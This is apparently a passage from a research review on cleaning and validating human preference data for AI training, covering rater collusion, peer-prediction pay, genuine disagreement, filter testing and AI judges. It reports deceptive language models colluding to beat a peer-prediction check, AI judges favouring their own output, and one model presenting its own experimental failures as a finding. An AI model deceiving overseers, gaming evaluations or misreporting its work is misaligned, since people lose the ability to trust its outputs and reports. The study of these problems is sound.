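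Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defenses. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and by January 2025 it was adding logins and further tests to keep out bots. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues wrote that they knew of no leaderboard that protected against selected prompts or added models. All three studies tested attacks on copies of the data, so they show that manipulation is possible but not that it has happened.

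### Finding raters who agree too much

Colluding raters may be detectable because they agree more often than independent raters would. Two people who are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently agree on about 68% of items. If they agree on 95 out of 100, it is almost certainly not a coincidence. The threshold for suspecting collusion has to be high, because a project with 200 raters has 19,900 pairs to compare. If every pair shares 100 items, one or two honest pairs will agree on 85 or more by chance.

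High agreement between two raters isn't suspicious by itself. Two raters who are each right 97% of the time will agree on 94% of items, but they will also agree with everyone else more often than average. Colluders agree with each other much more than their agreement with the rest of the crowd would predict.

Suppose two colluders give the right answer on half the items and the same wrong answer on the other half. Each agrees on 50% of the items with an honest rater who is right 80% of the time. By the formula for agreement rates, the colluders are therefore no more accurate than a coin flip. Two independent raters with that accuracy should agree with each other half the time, but the colluders agree every time.

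Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, turn this idea into a method for whole groups of raters. It starts with a table of how often each pair of raters agrees. If honest raters follow the Dawid–Skene model, a few numbers per rater explain all the agreement rates among them, and the method looks for raters who fit this pattern. It proceeds as follows:

1. Separate the regular pattern in the table from isolated exceptions, and fill in the gaps for pairs of raters who share no items.
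2. Try to reconstruct each rater's row of agreement rates from the rows of other raters, and put raters whose rows explain one another in the same group.
3. Decide which of the two resulting groups is honest.
4. Combine the labels of the dishonest group into a single vote, and add it to the honest raters' labels.

Step 3 needs outside information, because the labels don't show which group is honest. The developer can assume that honest raters form the majority, or vouch for at least one rater and trust that rater's group. The method also assumes that honest raters do better than chance and make mistakes independently, and that the colluders can't see the honest raters' labels. For a choice between two answers, it needs at least five honest raters.

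Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method on 60 simulated raters and on six real datasets to which they added simulated colluders. In the simulated data, it identified colluders almost perfectly when they gave correct answers on every item they weren't trying to corrupt. With one trusted rater, it was usually more accurate than the alternatives, even when most raters were dishonest. Its accuracy dipped on some real datasets when only 10% of raters were colluding.

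The method also missed colluders who behaved like ordinary raters on most items and corrupted only a few. Suppose two raters coordinate on 5% of items and otherwise judge independently, with 80% accuracy. They agree with each other on 69.6% of items, compared with 68% for an honest pair, a difference too small to detect with 100 shared items. Yet coordinating on 5% of items may be enough to skew the feedback about a particular company or politician if that 5% includes every item about them.

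Honest raters can look like colluders too. If a group of raters dislikes long answers, their choices will be similar, and the assumption that raters make mistakes independently fails. A conspiracy also looks the same in the agreement table as 20 strangers who all use the same chatbot. The developer would probably want to find both, but may want to treat them differently.

### Paying for informative answers

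A developer can also try to make honest work pay better than cheating. The median-based algorithm in the previous section limits what raters can gain by exaggerating their preferences, but it gives them no reason to make an effort. Paying raters whenever they agree with each other doesn't give them one either, because they can all choose the option on the left every time and earn the maximum.

Peer prediction pays raters according to how much their answers reveal about other people's answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Suppose the developer knows that when one rater honestly prefers A, another rater will choose A 70% of the time, and that when the first prefers B, the second will choose A 40% of the time. The first rater's report therefore implies a forecast of the second rater's choice, and the developer pays the first according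 to the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to what the second actually chose. For a rater who prefers A, the average score is

honest report: 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61

false report: 0.7 × ln 0.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = −0.79

The rater therefore earns more by answering honestly, as long as the second rater is honest too. Adding a constant makes the payments positive. But the developer has to know the 70% and 40% in advance.

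Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) avoids this by asking each rater which answer they prefer and what share of people will prefer each one. A choice scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 40% choose B but everyone predicted 25%, choosing B scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, while choosing A scores ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. Raters also get a separate score for accurate predictions. Someone with a minority taste can therefore do well, which is useful for preference data. But the method needs an extra question and many raters per item.

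Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use ordinary labels on several items. Their score compares two raters in two ways:

score = agreement on shared items − agreement on unrelated items

For the second part, the developer compares one rater's label on one item with the other rater's label on a different item. Careful raters should agree there only by chance. If the software shuffles the sides, the scores are:

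| What both raters do | Agreement on shared items | Agreement on unrelated items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always click left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they prefer | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The score also rewards effort. A rater who reads half the items and clicks at random on the rest agrees with a careful partner on 65% of shared items and scores 0.15, half of what a careful rater scores.

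The last row shows how colluders can still beat honest raters. Raters who always choose the longer answer agree on every shared item, but on unrelated items they agree only half the time, because the longer answer is on the left about half the time. They score 0.5 without reading the answers. Two raters who copy the same chatbot can beat honest raters in the same way, whether or not they know about each other.

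Random pairing makes this riskier for a small group. Suppose the longer answer matches a careful rater's choice 60% of the time, so a colluder paired with a careful rater earns 0.1. If a share f of the crowd always picks the longer answer, the average scores are

colluder: 0.5f + 0.1(1 − f)

careful rater: 0.1f + 0.3(1 − f)

Once the share of raters who collude, f, is above one third, colluding pays better than rating carefully, so every careful rater has a reason to join even before colluders are a majority. Pairing raters with someone the developer trusts removes this incentive, because a colluder then earns 0.1 and a careful rater 0.3, but it takes more of the trusted person's time.

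### Bonuses or proportional pay

The developer must also decide how a rater's score determines pay. Liu and colleagues compare two contracts for a rater whose work the developer checks n times, for example with repeated items. A bonus contract pays a base salary, plus a fixed bonus if the rater passes enough checks. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed.

The benchmark is an ideal case in which the company sees exactly how much care the rater takes. With either contract, the company does worse than this, because checks are partly luck and the researchers assume that raters dislike risk. A careful rater may miss the bonus by one repeat, so the company has to pay extra to make the job attractive. The company's shortfall shrinks in proportion to

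bonus contract: 1 / √(n × log n)

linear contract: 1 / n

Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its previous size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can improve on linear pay's 1/n rate. The bonus does worse because raters can adjust their effort gradually and aim just far enough above the pass mark. If they could choose only among a few fixed levels, the shortfall from a bonus would shrink exponentially. If raters didn't mind risk, a linear contract could match the ideal with a single check. Liu, Cai and colleagues report the same slower rate for bonuses tied to golden questions.

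These results describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, not how large it is, so a bonus could still be good enough in practice. The quality of the checks may matter more than the type of contract. With linear pay, the shortfall is also inversely proportional to how informative each check is, which Liu and colleagues measure as

c² / (1 − c²η²)

Here η is the share of items that the company wants the rater to take seriously. For repeats, c is 1 − δ, where δ is the instability of a careful rater. For expert audits, c is c̄. With η = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and c̄ = 0.3, a repeat is about 31 times as informative as an audited item. If δ is instead 0.64, as the small three-day retest described earlier implies, a repeat is about 1.5 times as informative.

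If pay depends on answering repeated questions the same way, both contracts also give full pay to a strategic rater who always chooses the longer answer. A company that pays for self-consistency therefore needs another way to check what the rater's choices are based on.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to answers written by AI models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which can be much smaller, estimates how likely each answer is. An answer scores well if reading it helps the small model predict what another model wrote:

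score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

If the second answer is twice as probable given the first as it is without it, the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The method doesn't use the correct answer.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used DPO to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. A model with only 135 million parameters made the predictions. The DPO training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a model with seven billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

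Peer prediction was most useful when the models being tested were much stronger than the one checking them. Direct AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models five to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. According to the researchers, a weak model can't work out the answer by itself and so relies more on what it reads, which makes an honest answer more helpful and a deceptive one more harmful.

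The researchers tested the method on questions with known answers but did not give it the answers. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging which of two poems is better is probably closer to the humanities than to mathematics, so the method may not work well for preferences.

Collusion was a problem here too. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by being the only one to deceive, but the proof doesn't cover several models deceiving together. In one experiment with four models and a seven-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. With a much smaller predictor, honest models still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but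 the results were mixed when three were.

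## Telling error from real disagreement

Reliability estimates, filters and collusion tests all treat unusual labels as suspicious, but people also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 100 raters judge pairs of answers, one cautious and one direct. All of them read carefully, but 70 always prefer the cautious answer and 30 always prefer the direct one. A model that assumes each item has one correct preference will treat the cautious answer as correct every time. It will estimate that the 70 are always right and the 30 are always wrong, which rates the 30 as less accurate than someone clicking at random.

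Models that allow for reversed raters, such as Dawid–Skene, CrowdBT and the β model, even count the 30 votes for directness as votes for caution, so the item looks unanimous. A plain Bradley–Terry model would keep the 70–30 split as a score gap of 0.85.

In real data, the two camps would agree about most things. Suppose only one item in five requires a choice between caution and directness, and on the rest everyone shares a preference and follows it 90% of the time. The estimated accuracy is then 92% for the majority and 72% for the minority. If the developer weights votes by log(accuracy / error rate), the cautious answer gets 86% of the weight on the contested items, although only 70% of raters prefer it. Nor can the developer tell from a score of 72% whether a rater disagrees or is careless, because a member of the majority who clicked at random on nearly half the items would get the same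 score.

### Whether there is one preference to find

Huang, Zong and colleagues, whose RGPO method relabels items with a Dawid–Skene model, defend the single hidden preference as a statistical tool. They write that it is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" but combines conflicting labels into one usable signal. The practical case for this is strong because a developer usually trains one model, which has to be cautious or direct by default, and because some labels really are mistakes.

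*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) argues that on subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, the average judgment can define the right answer. It compares this to the US Supreme Court's 1957 obscenity test, which relied on an "average person" applying community standards. However, the paper assumes that opinions cluster around a single peak. In the 70–30 case there are two peaks, and the average describes someone who chooses caution 70% of the time, although none of the 100 raters does so.

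The opposing view, perspectivism, holds that developers should keep each rater's label and model the differences. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. The best argument for this position is that when labels are reduced to a single summary, whose view wins depends on who is in the rater pool. If the developer had recruited elsewhere and found a 40–60 split, the same method would have learned the opposite preference with equal confidence.

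Defenders of a single preference can reply that keeping every label also keeps the careless ones. Plank assumes that people usually give their best judgment, but the spam at Scale AI shows that some don't. Developers also may not want a model to learn every sincere view. Narimanzadeh and colleagues note that crowd raters' toxicity labels are associated with terms related to race and LGBTQ topics. Perspectivists can answer that developers should exclude a view openly, whereas a reliability model hides the exclusion by scoring dissenters as inaccurate.

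The perspectivists have the stronger argument on the 70–30 case. A method that counts the minority's 30 votes for the answer those raters rejected no longer summarizes what people prefer. A developer who still wants one preference can screen out careless raters by other means and then count everyone else equally.

### What mixed preferences do to a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the model learns to leave them out.

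Suppose the information is worth 10 to each of the 20% of people who need it and −1 to each of the others. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but the comparisons show only that 80% would rather not see it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

They also prove that Bradley–Terry scores fitted to mixed preferences rank answers by Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each alternative. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared. This rule can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers as cautious, direct, blunt, and the other 40 rank them as direct, blunt, cautious. The cautious answer wins 60% of votes against each of the others. The direct answer wins 40% against the cautious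 one and 100% against the blunt one, an average of 70%, so it comes first, although the cautious one would win if the blunt answer were removed.

To detect hidden context, the researchers train a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, an answer has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One pair can't separate the two quantities, since a gap of 1 with a combined spread of 1 gives 84%, and so does a gap of 2 with a spread of 2. Many comparisons can. An answer that 30% of people love and 70% hate will win about 30% of the time against good and bad rivals alike.

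The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labels record which answer is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They didn't tell the model which labels were which. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the text itself explained:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers)

The result was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected that something was missing. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using the spread to score each answer near the bottom of its range reduced that rate to 20% in one version of the method and 13% in another, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two points.

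A wide range of scores doesn't show why people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as a form of hidden context, so an answer that careless raters judged at random can look as divisive as one that careful raters disagree about.

### Choosing whose preferences count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) predicts how each rater would judge a new item. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women drawn equally from four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws matching raters, predicts their votes and combines the results. In a test on toxic comments, 18 online moderators each composed a jury, and their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for every juror.

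The 14% is evidence that the makeup of the jury matters, but not that the new classifications are better. In the 70–30 case, a jury of seven cautious and three direct raters would choose caution, while an evenly split jury would tie. Jury learning makes the choice of jury visible but leaves it to the developer. It also models a careless rater's habits as readily as a careful rater's taste, so someone still has to screen the raters.

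### Tests for real disagreement

With one label per person, a stable division of opinion can look the same as general indecision. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the population's preference as the average of each rater's probability of choosing an answer. That average is 70% if 70 people always choose the cautious answer and 30 never do, and also if all 100 choose it 70% of the time. Asking each person twice separates the two cases, because a person's two answers match 100% of the time in the first and 58% of the time in the second.

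Real preferences should also be consistent across related items. Someone who likes direct answers about medicine will probably like them about tax too. A developer can estimate a rater's taste from half of their labels and try to predict the other half, which won't work for someone who clicks at random.

Another sign of real disagreement is that dissenters agree among themselves. In the earlier example, where one item in five is contested, two raters from the same camp agree on 86% of items and two from different camps agree on 66%. A random clicker agrees with everyone about half the time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) looks for this pattern by splitting the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the rater and the particular pair of raters. In its case study, some pairs consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed, which random error wouldn't produce.

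Clusters don't prove sincerity, because 30 people who deliberately reverse every choice also agree with one another. It helps to check whether a cluster's disagreement with the majority is concentrated on certain topics. People who like directness depart from the majority only when the choice involves directness, whereas people who reverse every choice would also get obvious items wrong, such as which goldfish poem follows the rule about the letter g.

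| Rater | Same answer on repeats | Coherent choices | Agrees with other dissenters | Dissent limited to certain items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers direct answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks at random | Half the time | No | No | No |
| Reverses every choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always picks the longer answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if others do it too | Yes, where most prefer the shorter one |
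| Takes "helpful" to mean comforting | Yes | Yes | Yes, if others read it that way | Yes, mostly emotional topics |

The last rater passes every test but reads "helpful" differently from most of the others. Their choices are stable and coherent because they apply one standard throughout. They agree with raters who share their reading, and they stand out mainly where comfort and information conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect this. They suggest interviewing raters and checking statistically whether a question works differently for different groups. A difference in values may call for a chatbot that adapts to its user, while a difference in reading calls for clearer instructions. One way to test for the second is to give a random half of the raters a definition of "helpful". If dissent falls from 30% to 10% in that half, about two thirds of it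 came from the wording.

Raters can also say whether they stand by a label. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each judgment. They later reviewed their own and one another's labels, along with the explanations. Earlier raters had disagreed on all 500 items. The four raters found errors in their own labels on 37.6% of the items, so the data contained both real ambiguity and plain mistakes. They rejected a colleague's label on 51.6%, which is weaker evidence of error because they may have rejected a legitimate minority view.

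### How much disagreement is real

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if raters chose opposite answers and at least one preference was more than slight. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then classified 50 such pairs from each dataset, sometimes with several causes per pair. The most common causes were:

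| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than rater error. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers being compared, and none of their ten categories covers a careless rater. If someone clicks at random when one answer is much longer than the other, the resulting disagreement would probably count as a dispute about length. MultiPref includes rater identifiers, so a better test would be to check whether the same people favor the longer answer each time.

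They also found that ordinary reward models don't recognize divisive items. Given one strongly divisive pair and one on which raters agreed, a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref picked out the divisive one 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A model that predicts a range of scores and learns from every rater's label did so 62% of the time, with the same accuracy on preferences, but that is still too weak for decisions about single items. AI judges don't solve the problem either. The one they tested named a winner about as often when raters diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

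Safety ratings provide stronger evidence of systematic disagreement because many people judged the same items. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) includes a set of 350 chatbot conversations, all judged by the same 123 people in the US. Safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. The experts saw a danger that the crowd didn't in 30%, and the crowd saw one that the experts didn't in only 4%. Random errors largely cancel out among so many raters, so the two groups must have applied different standards or known different things.

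Demographic groups explain only some of the variation in raters' labels. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzed 253 DICES raters and found no clear differences by race or gender alone, but clearer ones when it combined the two. South Asian women were less likely than white raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were less likely to call one unsafe. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation in labels may come from how individuals react to particular items. A developer therefore can't infer a person's preferences from their background alone.

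### Whom quality filters remove

In the 70–30 case, each rater who prefers directness agrees with only 29 of the other 99, whereas someone who clicks at random agrees with about half. A filter that removes the raters with the lowest agreement would therefore remove all 30 honest dissenters before it removed anyone who clicks at random.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how filters perform on real raters. They considered 22 datasets and found two that still included known spammers and had several people's answers to each question. The known spammers were 19 of the 123 raters in DICES and 40 of the 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in a survey. They ranked raters by average agreement with others and by two established scores, CrowdTruth and MACE, then removed the lowest-ranked raters. CrowdTruth penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous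 items, and MACE estimates how often a rater answers from habit instead of judging the item.

A filter beats doing nothing only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On DICES, MACE and average agreement met that standard while removing fewer than 10% of raters, but CrowdTruth soon failed it. On the survey, no method met it at any cutoff. Once the methods removed more than about 5% of raters, they all moved the average answer away from the genuine raters' average.

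The filters failed partly because they rely on spammers answering erratically. Most spammers' answers resembled everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always gives the most common answer will agree with many people. In simulations, all three methods caught random clickers well, but only MACE worked on raters who always gave the most common answer, and only on DICES. The spam lists came from earlier quality checks, so some people on them may have been honest.

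Checks that don't rely on agreement can also affect groups unequally. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their published counts imply that they removed 14 of 61 men (23%) but 5 of 62 women (8%), and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of 22 Latine raters. A gap as large as the one between men and women would arise by chance only a few times in 100. But comparing raters by gender, ethnicity and age gives chance several opportunities to produce such a gap, so finding one isn't strong evidence of a pattern. The men may have been more careless, or more of them may have honestly considered every conversation safe.

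Projects meant to capture diverse views also remove many people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) excluded about 25% of its recruits, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues removed more than 350 raters from Community Alignment. Failing an attention check is better evidence of carelessness than disagreeing with the majority, but a filter can still change the result if the people who fail have different views. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, found that less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores. Developers can check for this by comparing the removed and remaining raters' answers on contested items. If 60% of the removed raters preferred directness but only 30% of the remaining ones did, the filter has lowered the measured preference for directness.

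### Fitting groups and reliability together

A model can allow for both real disagreement and carelessness by giving each group its own scores and each rater their own reliability. If rater k belongs to group g and takes a share c of items seriously, a simple version is

P(rater k prefers A to B) = c × σ(a_g − b_g) + (1 − c) × 1/2

Here a_g and b_g are the scores that group g gives the two answers. The developer can fit the model with EM, treating each rater's group as the hidden value. In this version, a careless rater is equally likely to pick either answer, rather than reversing a preference. The model therefore can't account for 30 people who consistently choose directness by treating them as unreliable members of the majority, and has to put them in a second group.

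Telling a rater who prefers directness from one who flips a coin takes many labels per rater. Suppose the first chooses the more direct response on 90% of contested items and the second does so on 50%. A single direct choice is then only 1.8 times as likely to come from the first rater as from the second. Eight direct choices out of ten are 4.4 times as likely, and ten out of ten are about 360 times as likely. MultiPref has an average of 184 labels per rater, so if a fifth of the items were contested, a typical rater would have about 37 useful labels. But the number of labels varies widely between raters, and Huang, Zong and colleagues found that the MultiPref raters with the lowest estimated reliability had mostly judged very few items.

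The data also need rater identifiers, overlap between raters, and items on which the groups agree. The model can use the agreed items to estimate how careful each rater is, then use that estimate to interpret the rater's choices on contested items. Having raters judge some items twice provides a second measure of care that doesn't depend on the groups.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* fits a related model with effects for race, gender, age and education, plus a separate term for each rater and each conversation. The rater term measures how readily someone calls a conversation unsafe, not how reliable they are. The rater and conversation terms alone explained 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60%, so grouping raters by their choices may be more useful than grouping them by demographics.

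The developer has to choose how many groups to sort raters into. Dissenters look careless if there are too few groups, while too many cause the model to treat random clicks as real tastes. A reasonable way to choose the number is to test how well the model predicts labels it hasn't seen, since patterns fitted to random clicks won't predict them. This test won't detect raters who all copy the same chatbot, because their choices are predictable too.

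## Testing whether the cleaning helped

Cleaning preference data often makes the trained model worse. In 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset that Yeh and Li tested, the model trained on cleaned data got a lower average score from a reward model than the one trained on the original data, so developers need to test each filter before relying on it. Without an answer key, they can't count how many of the remaining labels are right. Agreement between raters is a poor substitute because it rises whenever the filter removes dissenters, even if the dissenters were right.

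### Why higher agreement proves nothing

Suppose five people judge every item by flipping a coin, so any two of them agree half the time. The developer then deletes one randomly chosen minority vote from each item that has any:

| Votes on the item | Share of items | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6.25% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 31.25% | 60% | 100% |
| 3–2 | 62.5% | 40% | 50% |
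| All items | 100% | 50% | 69% |

Deleting the remaining minority votes raises agreement to 100%, but the majority choice on every item is unchanged and still the result of coin flips.

Selecting items has a similar effect. To keep a "high-agreement subset", Anthropic built TASTE, a test of how well AI models judge research proposals, from pairs where researchers were confident and their scores were far enough apart. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of the 92 pairs, and Anthropic reports 83% agreement on those 50. That figure is useful for judging models on those pairs, but it would probably overstate how often researchers agree about proposals in general.

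### Planting bad raters

The cheapest test adds fake raters to the dataset and requires no new labels from people. The developer copies the lists of items that some real raters judged and fills in made-up judgments: random choices, always the left option, always the longer response, always the opposite of the majority, or whatever a chatbot picks. The developer then runs the whole cleaning procedure on the enlarged dataset and counts how many of the fake raters it catches.

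Shejole and colleagues added fake raters until fakes made up 44.4% of the pool, which tests how many fakes a method can withstand. A developer checking a filter for everyday use would do better to add only a few, such as 20 fake raters to 400 real ones, because a large group changes the consensus that the filter relies on. If the filter catches 16 of the 20, its catch rate is 80% with a standard error of nine percentage points, so the developer should repeat the test with new fakes.

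Counting the honest raters a filter wrongly removes is harder, because the developer usually can't tell whether a flagged rater is honest. The developer can ask trusted colleagues to do the task under ordinary accounts and see whether the filter flags them. Simulated honest raters also help, especially ones with minority tastes. If a filter catches 18 of 20 random clickers but also removes 6 of 10 honest raters who prefer direct answers, it is partly filtering for taste.

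Testing a filter on simulated bad raters can make it look better than it is, because the developer invents the bad behavior. A filter designed to catch random clicking will catch simulated random clicking, but the known spammers in earlier studies mostly answered much like everyone else. The simulated raters should therefore include difficult cases, such as raters who read 70% of the items and guess on the rest.

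### Predicting the labels of untouched raters

The developer can set aside the uncleaned labels of a random tenth of the raters. The developer then fits one model to the cleaned labels of the other raters and another to their original labels, and compares how well the two models predict the labels set aside. A third model, fitted to the original labels after deleting as many at random as the cleaning removed, shows how much of any change comes from having less data.

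Accuracy alone can miss the damage a filter does. Suppose people split 70–30 on an item, and the filter deletes so many dissenting labels that the model's prediction moves from 70–30 to 90–10. Both predictions favor the majority's answer, so both are right 70% of the time. But log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the label that occurred), rises from 0.61 to 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%.

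The held-out raters include some careless ones, which gives the uncleaned data a slight advantage. If 10% of raters click at random, a 70–30 split among careful raters becomes 68–32 in both the uncleaned data and the held-out labels, so a filter that correctly restores 70–30 predicts the held-out labels slightly worse. The test also can't detect shared bias, since the held-out raters will mostly make the same mistake.

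Using a different kind of judge for the comparison reduces that last problem. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) ranked 20 chatbots using ten AI judges, then compared the result with a ranking based on human votes. Weighting the judges by estimated reliability raised the rank correlation from 0.970 to 0.996, which is about what you would get by swapping three pairs of neighbors in the human ranking. But the chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to Dolly, a much weaker early chatbot, so most of the ranking was easy to get right.

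### Splitting the raters in two

The developer can also split the raters randomly into two halves, clean each half separately, and compare the two sets of scores. Deleting a tenth of the labels at random should make the scores slightly less similar, because each half has less data. If a filter deletes a tenth of the labels and the scores become more similar, the filter has removed labels that were less consistent than average.

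The developer has to split the raters before cleaning their votes. In the coin-flip example, if the developer deletes all the minority votes first, the halves will agree on every item they share. If the split comes first, the halves will still agree only half the time.

This test measures repeatability, which a biased filter can improve. For example, a rule that keeps only votes for the longer answer would make the halves agree perfectly.

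### Training with and without the cleaning

The most direct test is to train one model on the original labels and another on the cleaned ones, then have new people compare their answers. Both should start from the same base model and use the same settings. Training each version several times with different random seeds shows how much models trained on the same data differ. Another useful comparison is a model trained on the original data after deleting as many labels at random as the cleaning removed.

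The judges should see both answers together, without knowing which model wrote which. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) used votes on Arena to show that people's standards have risen. Many models on Arena are fixed versions that people judge repeatedly over months. If one group rated the old model in spring and another rated the new one in autumn, rising standards could hide a real improvement.

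Small gains take many judgments to detect. If people prefer the cleaned version 53% of the time, the developer needs about 2,200 comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. New judges from the same recruitment site may also share the first group's biases, so the developer should have someone run the code or check the facts in a sample of the answers.

### When the judge is an AI model

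Because thousands of human judgments are expensive, many researchers use an AI judge. The main gains reported for RE-PO and RGPO, for example, were measured by AI judges. The test becomes circular if the judge has the same bias as the filter. Suppose both favor long answers. The filter deletes labels that rank the shorter answer higher, the trained model writes longer answers, and the judge rates them higher, even if readers don't.

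Current models are also biased toward their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, which grades such work with the rubric it uses for employees, and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model can also misread its own mistakes. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

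A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. A comment on the forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggests that self-preference arises because a model has to work out its own answer before it can judge another, and two copies of one model tend to reach the same answer.

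AI judges can also produce very consistent rankings that people disagree with. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested a shortcut in which an AI judge compares every model with one common opponent. For the 12 opponents it lists, the shortcut rankings ordered about 95% to 98% of model pairs the same way as a full ranking, in which the same kind of judge compared every model with every other. They matched the order from human Arena votes on only about 71% to 77% of pairs. Part of that gap may come from different prompts, since Arena visitors write their own.

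However, a filter doesn't necessarily score well when the same model also judges the results. Yeh and Li used GPT-4o in both roles. After they deleted the labels it disagreed with, it rated the resulting answers at least as good as the original model's only 49% of the time on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2, among the lowest rates for any method.

A developer who needs an AI judge should choose one that is unrelated to the filter and the trained model, and have people judge a random sample of the same pairs. Suppose the AI judge picks the cleaned version in 58% of 2,000 pairs. On the 400 pairs that people also judge, the AI picks the cleaned version 57% of the time and people pick it 51% of the time. The AI judge therefore overstates the preference for the cleaned version by about six points, and the corrected result is 52%. The correction has a standard error of about three points, so the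 cleaning may have had no effect.

### How few votes change the result

A ranking can also depend on a handful of labels, in which case a filter may decide the winner by deleting them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, developed a way to find those labels. Trying every possible deletion is hopeless, since even choosing two votes out of 57,477 allows 1.65 billion combinations. Their method instead works as follows:

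1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Take two models with close scores and estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them.
3. Delete the votes that contribute most to the leader's advantage, up to a set limit.
4. Refit the scores exactly and check whether the order has changed.

Because of the last step, every reversal the method reports is real, although it can miss some. On about 50,000 votes, it takes less than three minutes on a laptop. The number of deletions needed to change the top model varied widely:

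| Leaderboard | Judges | Total votes | Votes deleted |
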